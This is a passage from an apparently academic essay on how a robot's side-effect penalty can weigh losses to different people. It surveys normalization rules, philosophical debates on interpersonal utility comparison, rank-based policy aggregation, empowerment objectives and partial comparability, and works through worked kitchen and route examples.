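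The last row of the table comes from asking the students about gambles with their own lives. Suppose the milk drinker would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk of death to have his milk, and the tea drinker at most a one-in-a-billion risk to have the kettle on the left. If death has a value of 0, the milk drinker's loss from going without milk is a millionth of his loss from dying. On this scale the allergic student's expected loss is 100,000 times the milk drinker's, and the robot disinfects the surface.

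The result improves because death is now at the bottom of everyone's scale. The designer has to assume that dying is equally bad for everybody, which is much easier to accept than assuming that everybody's worst kitchen is equally bad. If the robot's mistake killed an 85-year-old caretaker, the loss would be 1, the same as for a 20-year-old student with several times as many years ahead of her. Whether someone accepts this depends on whether they think every death counts the same or weigh deaths by the years lost.

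### Slight preferences, low hopes and a waterway

The tea drinker barely cares whether the kettle is moved, but we can't tell this from his values for the ten kitchen states. The unit is arbitrary, so we can call a difference between two states small only by comparing it with something else in his life, and the list contains only kitchen states. A completely indifferent person adds nothing to the penalty, but under range normalization a person with even the faintest preference can add a full unit. If a second tea drinker felt the same way about the kettle, moving it would add twice as much to the penalty under the sum rule as the allergic student's death.

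Preferences can also be weak because a person has given up. A student who has cooked on a single ring for years may no longer want to make anything that needs more. Another student may value each of the stove's four rings equally. If the robot breaks three rings, the range-normalized losses are 0 for the first student and 0.75 for the second. If it then breaks the last ring, the first student loses a further 1 and the second a further 0.25.

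Dividing the first student's value function by its small range gives more weight to losing the little she still wants, but no normalizer can recover losses that her value function no longer includes.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, objects to a related consequence of the zero-one rule, which assigns 0 to each person's worst situation and 1 to their best. Under this rule, other things equal, society can increase total utility by educating people to have simple desires. People who are pleased with less generally have stronger claims, because it takes less to bring them close to their maximum. A robot that keeps relearning people's values has a similar incentive to lower their hopes. If the second student also gave up on elaborate meals, the robot could break three rings without penalty.

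A designer may also want to protect something that isn't a person, such as the waterway that the kitchen drains into. A waterway makes no choices that the robot could learn a value function from, so the designer has to write one, perhaps with a score of 10 for clear water full of fish and 0 for a lifeless ditch. After range normalization, killing everything in the water counts as a loss of 1, whether the top score was 10 or 10,000. That loss may equal a student's death or a missing pint of milk, depending on which outcomes the students' ranges cover. The designer can then adjust how much the waterway matters only through its caring coefficient.

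### Fact, fairness or convention

How damaging these cases are depends on why the designer normalizes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate three possible aims. A designer might believe that the gap between the best and worst outcomes really is the same size for everyone. Or they might accept that some people have more at stake but consider it unfair for those people to decide everything. The standard example is a "utility monster", whose preferences are so strong that a plain sum would always favor them. Or they might think there is no fact about how people's preferences compare, and use a common scale only to reach an equitable agreement, as in range voting, where every voter scores the options on the same fixed scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't say which aim is correct, and they disagree among themselves about whether we can learn anything from equal say about how moral theories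 really compare.

Range normalization over kitchen states is false as a factual claim, because death is worse than a breakfast without milk. The tea drinker makes the claim even less believable. Defending the factual reading requires a much broader list of outcomes and an explanation of why everyone's extremes on that list are equally far apart.

The fairness reading doesn't imply that the students' losses are equal, so pointing out that they differ doesn't refute it. But a limit on extreme preferences also restricts people who have good reason for such preferences. Equal influence is a reasonable way to choose a color for the kitchen walls, but the allergic student isn't a utility monster, and it would be strange to tell her that fairness requires the robot to buy milk. Giving equal influence to everyone's present preferences can also perpetuate whatever unfairness has lowered some people's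 hopes.

People can have good reasons to reject a convention, even though it can't be false. The allergic student would never agree to a scale on which her death and a missing pint of milk count the same, so a robot that imposes that scale on her isn't carrying out an agreement. The comparison with range voting is also imperfect, because a nearly indifferent voter can score the options 5 and 6 and leave the decision to others, while normalization always stretches the tea drinker's scores to 0 and 1.

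The waterway fits the conventional reading best, because the people in the building can agree to give the water a certain weight. If a waterway has no welfare, there is no fact for the normalizer to get right. It is also doubtful that anyone can be unfair to a waterway. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss a parallel objection to giving moral theories equal say, which is that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory.

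### Robbins on science and value

Economists' doubts about the factual reading owe much to Lionel Robbins. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) criticized a popular argument for redistribution. Its proponents argued that people value an extra pound less as their income rises, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one should increase total satisfaction. Robbins replied that the premise only compares one person's uses of money with each other, so a conclusion about two people requires an entirely different assumption.

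He contrasted two disagreements. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A or watch what A chooses. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking won't settle it, because A and B may each claim to get more. A blood test wouldn't settle it either, because it doesn't measure satisfaction.

Robbins gives the example of a member of another civilization who insists that his caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as the people below it. Robbins wrote that we could be indignant but couldn't prove the man wrong. In terms of value functions, the man multiplies his own caste's values by ten, which changes nobody's choices. Robbins concluded that such comparisons between people are "essentially normative" and have no place in pure science.

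Many readers took this as a ban on comparing people at all. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* corrects them by quoting a 1938 article in which Robbins called most political calculations that don't treat people as if they were equal "morally revolting". He only wanted economists to say that welfare has increased if people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, and to admit that the justification for assuming equal capacity is more ethical than scientific.

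A designer could report a penalty in the same way. The job has a penalty of 1.03 if the gap between best and worst outcomes matters equally to Ana, Ben and Carla, and 1.90 if losing everything at the baseline matters equally to them. Both conditions differ slightly from the equality Robbins had in mind, which was that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. His equality wouldn't apply to the allergic student and the milk drinker, because their circumstances are so different.

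Robbins's argument is strongest against the idea that choices alone can settle a comparison between people. It gives less support to the claim that such comparisons can't be right or wrong, because when two people disagree and no test can decide between them, one may still have better evidence.

### If welfare is preference satisfaction

Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the comparison is settled by one common view of welfare, on which people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer it to be, whatever they feel about it. If Ira and Jill each get the outcome they rank highest, their preferences are satisfied as fully as possible, so they must be equally well off. They must also be equally well off if each gets the outcome they rank lowest, because neither then has any preference satisfaction. Someone who claims that Jill's bottom is lower than Ira's must appeal to something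 besides preference satisfaction, such as how much she suffers.

Hausman concluded that if people's preferences have a best and a worst point and their strength is measurable, the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare preferences between people. Two fixed points determine a whole scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer. He thought no comparison was possible without a best and a worst point. He doesn't mention fairness in his argument, so he is defending the factual reading.

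The kitchen isn't a counterexample, because Hausman's scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, not just the options at hand. But the scale has the odd consequence that if two people lead the same life, the one who can imagine far greater bliss counts as less satisfied and therefore worse off.

Hausman's argument for range normalization depends on identifying welfare with preference satisfaction, a view he rejects because he finds the rule's verdicts so implausible. A designer therefore can't simply cite him in support of the rule.

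Critics have attacked different steps of Hausman's argument. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a reply to Hausman's article of the same title, argues that he fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only candidate. She adds that if a view of welfare must permit ethically acceptable comparisons, as Hausman requires, then other plausible views face problems too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that their alternative normalizations show that the zero-one rule is not the only candidate. Their reply is too quick, because a standard deviation can set a scale but does not obviously measure how fully someone's preferences are satisfied. With variance normalization, Ana's best outcome is one standard deviation above her mean and Ben's is 3.2 above his. Someone who concludes that Ben is better off at his best than Ana is at hers needs to explain what Ben has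 more of.

Amartya Sen called it dubious to defend the zero-one rule as fair, because other rules are just as symmetrical. As an alternative, he offered a rule in which each person's utilities start from 0 and add up to 1. Rawls describes the zero-one rule as giving everyone the same maximum utility and Sen's rule as giving everyone the same average.

In the kitchen, Sen's alternative gives the milk drinker 0.20 for each of the five states with milk and the allergic student 0.11 for each of the nine safe states. A missing pint of milk therefore counts for nearly twice as much as her death. The zero-one rule weights the two equally, and variance normalization gives her death more weight. All three rules treat people symmetrically, so symmetry can't be the reason for choosing one. Sen's alternative fails the mirror-image test described earlier, but variance normalization passes it and still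 disagrees with the zero-one rule, so Sen's point holds without his example. Hausman never appealed to symmetry, so the point doesn't affect his argument.

Rawls adds that rules of this kind assume people have similar capacities for satisfaction, which seems a lot to assume just to define a measure. He also objects that utilities derived from gambles depend on how people feel about taking risks. For example, two neighbors might feel the same about their best, ordinary and worst days. One would trade an ordinary day for a gamble between the best and worst days only if the chance of the best was at least 80%. The other would accept 50%. If an accident turns an ordinary day into the worst one, the loss is 0.80 for the cautious neighbor and 0.50 for the other. The cautious neighbor's loss counts 60% more because of their attitude to gambling. Rawls concludes that it is a moral question which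 measure, if any, is suitable for a conception of justice.

### Imagining oneself in another's place

John Harsanyi, whose theorem about weighted sums leaves the weights open, thought that people could estimate them by using their imagination. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, starts with someone who can't use a ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. People make such judgments all the time. He explains them with what he calls an extended utility function:

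U_i(A) = V(A_i, R_i)

Here U_i(A) is person i's utility in situation A, and A_i is everything available to i in that situation. R_i lists the psychological characteristics, produced by genes, education and experience, that make i's tastes differ from other people's. V here stands for the general psychological laws that turn circumstances and character into satisfaction, not for a learned value function. It is the same for everybody because R_i already accounts for all the differences between people.

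We judge how Jill is doing by imagining that we have her circumstances and her psychology. Harsanyi admits that we know little about V and will make significant mistakes, particularly about people from other cultures. The possibility of error doesn't make these judgments meaningless. If a group of people claim to get great pleasure from an esoteric kind of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may have no way of telling whether they are deceiving themselves, but he thinks few important decisions depend on cases like this.

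Harsanyi also suggested how to be impartial between people. In a 1955 article quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he has an individual judge each situation as if they had an equal chance of being in anyone's place. The best situation is then the one with the highest average utility. In the dormitory, almost everyone who had an equal chance of waking up as the allergic student or the milk drinker would want the robot to disinfect the surface. They would decide this from what they already know about dying and missing breakfast, without using a normalizer.

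The weak point is the function V. Multiplying V by any positive number that depends only on R_i changes the comparisons between people but not the choices it predicts, so no study of how circumstances and character lead to choices can determine V. Hausman made a similar objection. Psychological laws may explain how people come to have their preferences, but comparing people requires laws that connect those preferences to an impersonal measure of how well off people are, and he saw no evidence for such laws. Without that evidence, observers have to rely on imagination, and two observers may imagine different things.

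*Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* raises a different problem. An observer can't fully identify with Jill if she has characteristics that the observer couldn't acquire without becoming a different person. The paper proposes relying on sympathy, meaning care and concern for Jill, which doesn't require the observer to become her. It also allows sympathetic observers to differ, and bases comparisons on many of them instead of a single shared function. The robot's designer would therefore ask several people how serious each loss is and expect their answers to vary.

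### Welfare as a state of mind

Some people think welfare consists of how people feel. Yew-Kwang Ng (1997), for example, argued that economists should go back to happiness and to comparing it between people, instead of confining themselves to preferences. On this view, a value function learned from choices is at best indirect evidence about welfare, and rescaling it doesn't make it more direct.

Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, uses this view against the zero-one rule. Suppose two people each have the option they would choose over all others, but one is depressed and the other is happy. Even if we could read minds and knew this for certain, a defender of the rule would have to call them equally well off and dismiss the depression as irrelevant. Replying that nobody could be depressed with their favorite option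 doesn't help, because that is a claim about how choices relate to feelings, and the rule was supposed to make knowledge of feelings unnecessary.

Sevilla thinks we should compare people's attitudes to their own lives. He thinks types of brain state may correspond to types of attitude closely enough to make this possible. He leaves open whether the intensity of any single attitude could measure a person's overall well-being.

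Browning and Veit (2021), in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, are also optimistic about finding a factual answer. They review *The Pursuit of Happiness*, in which Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms take welfare to be pleasure but hold that there is no truth about how one person's pleasure compares with another's. Narens and Skyrms argue that people fall into conventions about relative units and mistake them for facts, and they recommend choosing a convention openly, through discussion. The result will depend on factors such as the participants' goodwill toward each other, and more than one outcome may be stable.

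Browning and Veit find it hard to make sense of the idea that there is no truth about which of two experiences is more intense. People have similar nervous systems with a common evolutionary origin, which might provide a natural basis for comparison. But Browning and Veit concede that nobody has yet measured pleasure this way and that the project may not succeed.

If they are right, each normalization is an empirical guess about feelings. Dividing by the range assumes that everyone's best and worst feelings are equally far apart, and dividing by the standard deviation assumes that everyone's feelings vary by the same amount. Some of these guesses will be poor for particular people, since depression can weaken a person's highs without making the lows milder. If Narens and Skyrms are right, there is nothing to guess, but the allergic student and the milk drinker would still have to agree on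 a unit before the robot could use it. The disagreement makes little difference to a robot that has only watched people's choices, because it has neither measured their feelings nor got them to agree on a unit.

### Utilities in a common unit

In the economics paper *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) compare people's utilities without making any claim about feelings. They call utilities comparable when they are all measured in a common unit. The simplest case is a good that everyone values at a constant rate. Suppose each person's utility is the number of hours of heating they get plus some personal function of everything else. One more hour of heating then raises everyone's utility by 1, so a difference of 3 is equivalent to three hours of heating for each of them.

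To generalize this, Caradonna and Raines replace the good with a family of changes to the state of society. They write φ_t(x) for the state that results from adding an amount t to state x. Adding nothing must leave the state as it was, and adding t and then t′ must be the same as adding t + t′ at once. The family is a unit for a utility function u if

u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every feasible amount t. Utilities are comparable if a single family φ is a unit for all of them. Since φ is defined on states of society, without reference to anybody's preferences, it can serve as an outside standard for everyone.

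The definition excludes some combinations. Suppose two people have the same preference for more heating, but we score one by the number of hours and the other by the square of that number. Going from 2 hours to 3 raises the first person's score from 2 to 3 and the second's from 4 to 9, so no change from 2 hours raises both scores by 1. The two scores therefore have no common unit, and adding them is not justified on this account.

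Caradonna and Raines also give a reason for adding comparable utilities. A planner who uses only the comparisons that a common unit justifies, and otherwise keeps to Kenneth Arrow's conditions, has to rank options by the sum of their utilities. Earlier theorems had similar conclusions, but they assumed that units were comparable, with no account of what made them so.

However, a group usually has more than one possible unit. For people who choose rationally under risk, three well-known rules each add up utilities, but in different units: Harsanyi's sum of expected utilities, relative utilitarianism, and the Nash product, which multiplies people's gains over a bad reference outcome. Multiplying numbers ranks options the same way as adding their logarithms, so the Nash product is also a sum, in a unit that measures proportional changes. Caradonna and Raines prove that when people's preferences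 are varied enough, every valid sum takes one of these three forms or is a simple combination of them.

In the running example, each rule would have the robot protect a different person. The table shows how much each sum rises if the robot does the job after removing one person's risk. The Nash product uses the worst state on each person's list as its baseline, and that state has a value of 0 for all three people.

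| Rule | What it adds up | Protecting Ana | Protecting Ben | Protecting Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities, original units | Expected value | 6 | 25 | 1.6 |
| Relative utilitarianism | Expected value divided by range | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Nash product | Logarithm of expected value | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

The last row puts people in the same order as dividing each loss by the person's own baseline. When a loss is small, the fall in the logarithm of a person's value is almost exactly the loss divided by the baseline. Attainable-value normalization in its simplest form is therefore close to the Nash product for small harms. The two diverge for large harms, because the logarithm falls without limit as a person's expected value approaches zero, while the fraction lost never exceeds 1.

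Caradonna and Raines say that choosing among the units requires further economic or normative considerations. Suppose a society has two people, Ana and Ben. Ana's utility is her own hours of heating, x₁, and Ben's is k times his own hours, k · x₂, where k is any positive number. If φ_t gives Ana t more hours and Ben t/k more, both utilities rise by t, so φ is a common unit. With k = 1, an hour for Ana counts the same as an hour for Ben, while with k = 0.1 it counts the same as ten hours for Ben. The utilities are comparable under Caradonna and Raines's definition in both cases, so the definition doesn't determine which k is right. By the same reasoning, Ana's and Ben's utilities would still have a common unit if the designer divided each by its standard deviation.

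Caradonna and Raines describe comparability as a benchmark for when a planner can justifiably treat utility differences as being on one scale, and they deny that the numbers measure what anyone feels. A designer can use their result to check that a sum is coherent and to say exactly which change counts as one unit for each person. The result gives less support to a penalty that counts only losses, because their theorem concerns sums in which one person's gain can offset another's loss.

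In the kitchen, under one possible unit, a pint of milk for the second student counts as much as a one-in-a-million reduction in the first student's risk of death. Under another, the same pint counts as much as saving the first student from certain death. Both units meet the definition, so the robot's designer needs a reason from outside the definition to prefer the first unit.

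## Weighing losses without statistical normalization

A designer who can't defend any particular normalizer may not need one. Voting methods, for example, use only each person's ranking of the options, which stays the same whatever unit we choose for that person's values.

### Ranks in place of amounts

In a Borda count with ten candidates, each voter gives nine points to their favorite, eight to the next, and so on down to none for the last. The candidate with the most points wins. A robot could in principle treat every policy as a candidate and rank them all for each bystander. But with 20 states and five possible actions in each, there are about 95 trillion policies, even if we leave out those that choose actions at random.

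Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, replace the counting with volumes. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies work like coordinates, so every policy is a point, and together the points fill a solid shape with flat sides. A person's return is the sum of the frequencies multiplied by that person's rewards. A flat cut through the shape therefore separates the policies worth more than v to the person from those worth less. If a policy has a return of v for person i, its standing with that person is

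F_i(v) = volume of the policies worth at most v to i / volume of all policies

A standing of 0.8 with Ben means he likes the policy at least as much as he likes 80% of all policies. Multiplying his rewards by ten changes v but not how he ranks the policies, so the standing stays at 0.8.

A policy is q-quantile fair if its standing is at least q with everyone. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always reaches 1/e, or about 37%, regardless of how many people there are or how much they disagree. Their proof uses the policy at the shape's center of mass. Grünbaum showed in 1960 that any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so this policy has a standing of at least 1/e with everyone.

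No higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose the robot must leave a scaffold at one of three sites every night, and each site bothers a different person. If it uses each site a third of the time, its policy has a standing of (2/3)², or 44%, with each of them, and any other mix leaves someone below that. As the number of sites and people grows, the best achievable figure falls toward 37%. (The paper's own example has people who each favor a different action. By its formula they would do better, at 56% with three actions.)

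The central policy does not depend on anyone's preferences, so 37% is only a lower bound. The max-quantile rule finds the highest q that some policy can reach. For each q it tries, it computes the return each person needs and checks whether any policy gives everyone at least that much. If several policies reach the same q, the paper chooses the one with the highest total return. This tie-break still requires a scale for the returns, and the paper uses range normalization.

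The Borda version adds up everyone's standings and picks the policy with the highest total. Since no standing can exceed 1, a policy whose standing is at least q with everyone gets at least a fraction q of the highest possible total.

### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on five simulated warehouses. Each is normal, at risk or having an incident, and the agent can monitor only one at a time. An unmonitored warehouse gets worse at each step with 50% to 80% probability. Each person cares about certain warehouses and loses between 100 and 250 for every step that an incident there goes unattended. The researchers multiplied each person's losses by a randomly drawn scale. With five people, the largest possible scale was 20 times the smallest. To estimate the volumes, they sampled 500,000 random policies and fitted a curve for each person.

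The table gives averages over ten instances of each version. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten people each cared about a random selection of warehouses. The Gini index is 0 when everybody does equally well and rises with inequality. The geometric mean of people's returns is close to zero if anyone gets almost nothing.

| Rule | Gini index, five people | Geometric mean, five people | Gini index, ten people | Geometric mean, ten people |
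|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian (raise the lowest return) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The sum rule gave almost no weight to one person. The egalitarian rule had a similar problem because all returns in this task are negative, so someone whose values are on a large scale looks badly off.

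This is good evidence that arbitrary scales can ruin a sum, but it doesn't show that ranks work better than normalization. Alamdari and colleagues scored the outcomes in range-normalized returns but tested the sum and egalitarian rules only on the raw scales. An egalitarian rule that raised the lowest range-normalized return would probably have produced a very low Gini index too, since the index is calculated from those same returns.

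### What ranks leave out

Ranking policies retains more information than ranking just three or four options. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 0.9 and 1 to Ana. An ordinary Borda count gives the middle action half as many points as the best, and would do the same if the middle action were worth 0.1. But the policies also include every mixture of the three actions. Measured by volume, always taking the middle action is at least as good for Ana as exactly 90% of the policies, or 10% if that action were worth 0.1. In this simple case, the standing equals the range-normalized value.

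The max-quantile and Borda rules both ignore how much one person has at stake compared with another. In the dormitory kitchen, the robot has time either to disinfect the surface or to buy milk, so a policy is a probability p of disinfecting. Its standing is p with the allergic student and 1 − p with the milk drinker, so the max-quantile rule sets p to 1/2. The Borda total is 1 for every p, so the Borda rule ranks all policies equally. Between the two routes through the building, the max-quantile rule takes each with probability 1/2, and the Borda rule takes route Y because two of the three bystanders prefer it. Both choices would be the same if Ben's loss were a thousand times larger.

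*Policy Aggregation* also gives every region of the shape the same weight, which is a choice of reference set. Suppose the robot's model lists two versions of route Y that differ only in which side of the corridor the robot keeps to, a difference nobody cares about. Policies that favor Y then take up more of the volume. A policy that takes Y with probability y now has a standing of y² with Ana and Carla and 1 − y² with Ben, so the max-quantile rule takes Y 71% of the time instead of 50%.

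Some voting rules use more than the order in which each person ranks the options. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) extends the Borda count to people who can say that they prefer a to b more than they prefer c to d, without putting a number on either preference. It then compares the strength of different people's preferences by rank. That would help when people have many options to compare, but in the kitchen each student has only one gap, so there is no other gap to rank it against. The Nash product also doesn't depend on the unit used to measure each person's values, but it needs a zero point for each person.

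### Money, time and health

The theory of common units specifies when a sum of utilities is coherent but leaves many units to choose from. One option is to measure harm in something outside people's value functions, such as money. The robot could ask how much each bystander would pay to avoid a loss.

Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, objects that measuring losses by willingness to pay favors the rich, who usually get less out of each extra dollar. If a broken lift delays a lawyer and a cleaner by the same half hour, the lawyer might pay 100 euros to avoid it and the cleaner 8. A robot that adds up euros would protect the lawyer ahead of twelve cleaners. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes a competitive market as maximizing a weighted sum of utilities, with weights that follow the principle of "one dollar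 one vote". A robot that added up willingness to pay would use similar weights. The designer could count a poor person's euros for more, but deciding how much more requires the interpersonal comparison that money was supposed to replace.

Losses can be measured in time, which is more evenly distributed than money, since everyone has 24 hours in a day. Gridworlds that give every agent −1 per step already do this. But a ten-minute delay may make one person miss a coffee break and another the last train home, and some harms, such as trampled flowers, aren't delays.

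Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, which multiplies each year of life by a number that is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. This measure easily gives the right answer in the kitchen example, because the allergic student might lose 60 such years and the milk drinker loses none. But most of what a robot can do to an office doesn't affect anyone's health. To cover those effects, the designer would have to combine health with other aspects of a good life, such as freedom and relationships, in one index. Pivato asks why the same index should suit two people with very different preferences and goals, and thinks this question is about as hard as comparing their utilities.

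In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argues for comparing people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Resources alone are a poor guide to capabilities because someone with an income well above the poverty line may need expensive kidney dialysis. He also argues for looking beyond desires, because people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want only what they can get. For the student who no longer wants more than one ring of the stove, a measure of what she can cook would still record the loss of the other three.

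### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, turn a related idea into an objective for an AI agent. A goal is any event that a person might want to bring about, and the agent estimates the probability V_g that the person would succeed if they tried. It doesn't need to know which goals the person actually has. It adds up the squares of these probabilities:

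X = Σ V_g²

Someone who can reach any of eight goals with certainty has X = 8, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Squaring each probability gives more weight to reliable options, so two certain goals count for 2, while four goals with a 50% chance each count for only 1. Probabilities need no normalizer because they lie between 0 and 1 for everyone. Heitzig and Potham chose them partly for this reason, and they note that no utility monster can dominate the result.

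With several people, the agent minimizes the sum of 1/X across them. The visitor who loses 40 of 80 rooms and the one who loses one of two both lose one bit. But the first loss raises the sum by 1/40 − 1/80 = 0.0125 and the second raises it by 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, so the second counts 40 times as much. The reachability measure described earlier gave the opposite ratio, with a penalty of 0.40 for the first loss and 0.01 for the second.

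This objective also protects a person's last choice. If two people have two options each, the sum is 1. Taking an option away from one of them raises that person's term alone to 1, so nothing the agent gives the other can make up for it. With more people, the protection weakens. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a later version of the work, replaces 1/X with 1/X^ξ and proves that the protection holds against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 other people. At ξ = 1, that is one person, so if two others each go from two options to more than four, their gains outweigh the loss. By choosing ξ, the designer decides how many people's gains can justify taking away someone's last alternative.

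Heitzig and Potham tested the method in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, without information about the person's goal. The test did not examine trade-offs between people, since it included only one person.

The main objection is that people value their abilities differently. A pianist and a swimmer who each lose the use of a finger may lose similar numbers of reachable goals but very different amounts of what they care about. The count also depends on how finely the model divides goals. Suppose Ana can do two things in the building, print and meet a friend, so X = 2. Losing either ability raises 1/X by 0.5. If the model treats printing eight kinds of document as eight goals, X becomes 9. Losing the printer then raises 1/X by 0.89, which is 64 times the increase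 of 0.014 from losing the ability to meet the friend.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests a compromise in which the agent gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and weights them accordingly. This would reduce the weight on documents that Ana never prints, but it would also require some of the knowledge about individuals that the method was meant to avoid.

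A common unit doesn't determine the weights either. Yang and colleagues, who measure empowerment in bits, left the bystander out of the assistant's objective in their main experiments. In a preliminary experiment, they trained the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. They tested this on 106 layouts where an assistant trained only for the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, while the user's reward fell significantly. Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize.

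### Verdicts that all plausible weights share

We can sometimes make a decision without knowing the exact weights. Sen gives the example of the emperor Nero and the burning of Rome. We can easily believe that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans lost, without having an exact scale for everyone's utility.

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, complained that economists considered only two extremes, in which people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. He proposed a continuum between them. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes the idea as a weighted sum with unknown weights. We specify which assignments of weights we consider possible, and one option is better than another only if it has the better weighted sum under every one of them. If we allow all positive weights,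 one option beats another only when it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and if we allow only one assignment, we get an ordinary weighted sum.

For the two routes, let w_A, w_B and w_C be the weights on one unit of Ana's, Ben's and Carla's losses. Route X costs Ana 6 and Carla 1.6, and route Y costs Ben 25. Under the sum rule, Y is better whenever

6 · w_A + 1.6 · w_C > 25 · w_B

Dividing by a normalizer c_i is the same as weighting by 1/c_i. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so we can fix Ana's weight at 1.

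| Source of the weights | w_B | w_C | Penalty for X | Penalty for Y | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.10 | 1.11 | 7.78 | 2.50 | Y |
| Standard deviation | 0.32 | 1.74 | 8.79 | 7.91 | Y |
| Own baseline | 0.20 | 5.00 | 14.00 | 5.00 | Y |
| Highest w_B with lowest w_C | 0.32 | 1.11 | 7.78 | 7.91 | X |

All three normalizations favor route Y, and so does every weighted average of their weights, because the condition is an inequality between sums. A designer who is unsure which normalization is right can therefore send the robot along route Y.

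The last row shows how much a shared verdict depends on the set of weights considered. If the designer lets each person's weight vary independently between the lowest and highest values in the table, one combination narrowly favors X, so there is no shared verdict. Adding the mean absolute deviation or the mean absolute difference to the set has the same effect, because both favor X. The designer needs a reason to exclude them, such as the geometric argument for variance, but that argument was partly a matter of taste.

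It therefore helps to report, along with the verdict, how far off the weights can be before the verdict changes. Suppose Ben's weight is too low by some factor and Ana's and Carla's are too high by the same factor. Y remains the better route until that factor reaches 1.76 under range normalization, 1.67 when each person's own baseline is the normalizer, and only 1.05 when the standard deviation is.

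Larger differences in harm are much less sensitive to the choice of scale. If route X exposed fifty people with Ana's values and Ana's risk, the total would be 300 on the original scale, compared with 25 for Ben. Y is better on the original scale and also under all four measures of spread and the baseline, where the harm on X is at least about twelve times the harm on Y. Pivato expects many real decisions to be of this kind, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

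Under the maximin rule, the three normalizations disagree on the original two routes, and only the standard deviation favors X. Y harms only Ben, so any weights that favor Y under maximin also favor it under the sum rule. It is therefore harder for all three normalizations to agree on Y under maximin.

### Acting on a split verdict

The standard deviation gives the original job a penalty about three times as large as the range does. Averaging the penalties from the different normalizations and picking the lowest average would therefore give the standard deviation about three times as much influence as the range, for no good reason.

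The robot would do better to look for a third route. Suppose route Z takes twice as long as Y and also spares Ana and Carla, but exposes Ben to a 25% risk instead of 50%. His expected loss is then 12.5. Z ranks above both X and Y under all three normalizations, with either the sum rule or maximin, so the robot can avoid the disputed comparison by taking a slower route.

If there is no such route, the robot can ask. The most useful question is a plainly worded one about the comparison whose result depends on which weights are used: is it worse for Ben to run this risk, or for Ana and Carla to run theirs? Pivato distinguishes two reasons why a comparison might be incomplete, and they call for different questions. There may be a true answer that we don't know, in which case the robot should ask for information, such as how much Ben needs the lift that day. Or there may be no fact about whose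 loss is larger, and someone with the authority to decide must do so.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* shows that a robot can have its own reason to ask questions, even though they take time. In its example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the robot can't undo the action. If the person discounts each step of delay by 1%, the robot preserves most of their power by waiting for the order and one confirmation. More confirmations would waste time and give the person more chances to make a mistake.

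Doing nothing is a sensible default if the job can wait, but a robot that stops to ask whose office to save from a burst pipe may lose both. When the robot already has a plan, keeping it unless all the admitted weights favor a change prevents a series of switches that leaves it with a worse plan. Suppose the weights disagree about whether X or Y is better, and also about whether Y is better than a slightly riskier version of X. A robot that switches freely between options it can't rank could go from X to Y and then to the riskier X, which is worse than X on every scale. The drawback of keeping the existing plan is that the result may depend on which plan the robot considered first.

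### Weights that people set

An answer to the robot's question also narrows the set of weights. If people judge that route Y is better, the designer can discard all weights for which 25 · w_B exceeds 6 · w_A + 1.6 · w_C. With enough such answers, people set the weights and nobody has to pick a normalizer. If the robot then relearned Ben's values in a smaller unit, his losses would become larger numbers, but the same answers would give him a smaller weight, and the two changes would cancel.

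Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, used this approach to learn how people weigh the goals of a heart transplant system, rather than how they weigh individual people. Participants compared two sets of yearly results, which covered life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant, access for two disadvantaged groups and the distance hearts travel. After each answer, the program discarded the weights inconsistent with it and chose a new pair of results to compare.

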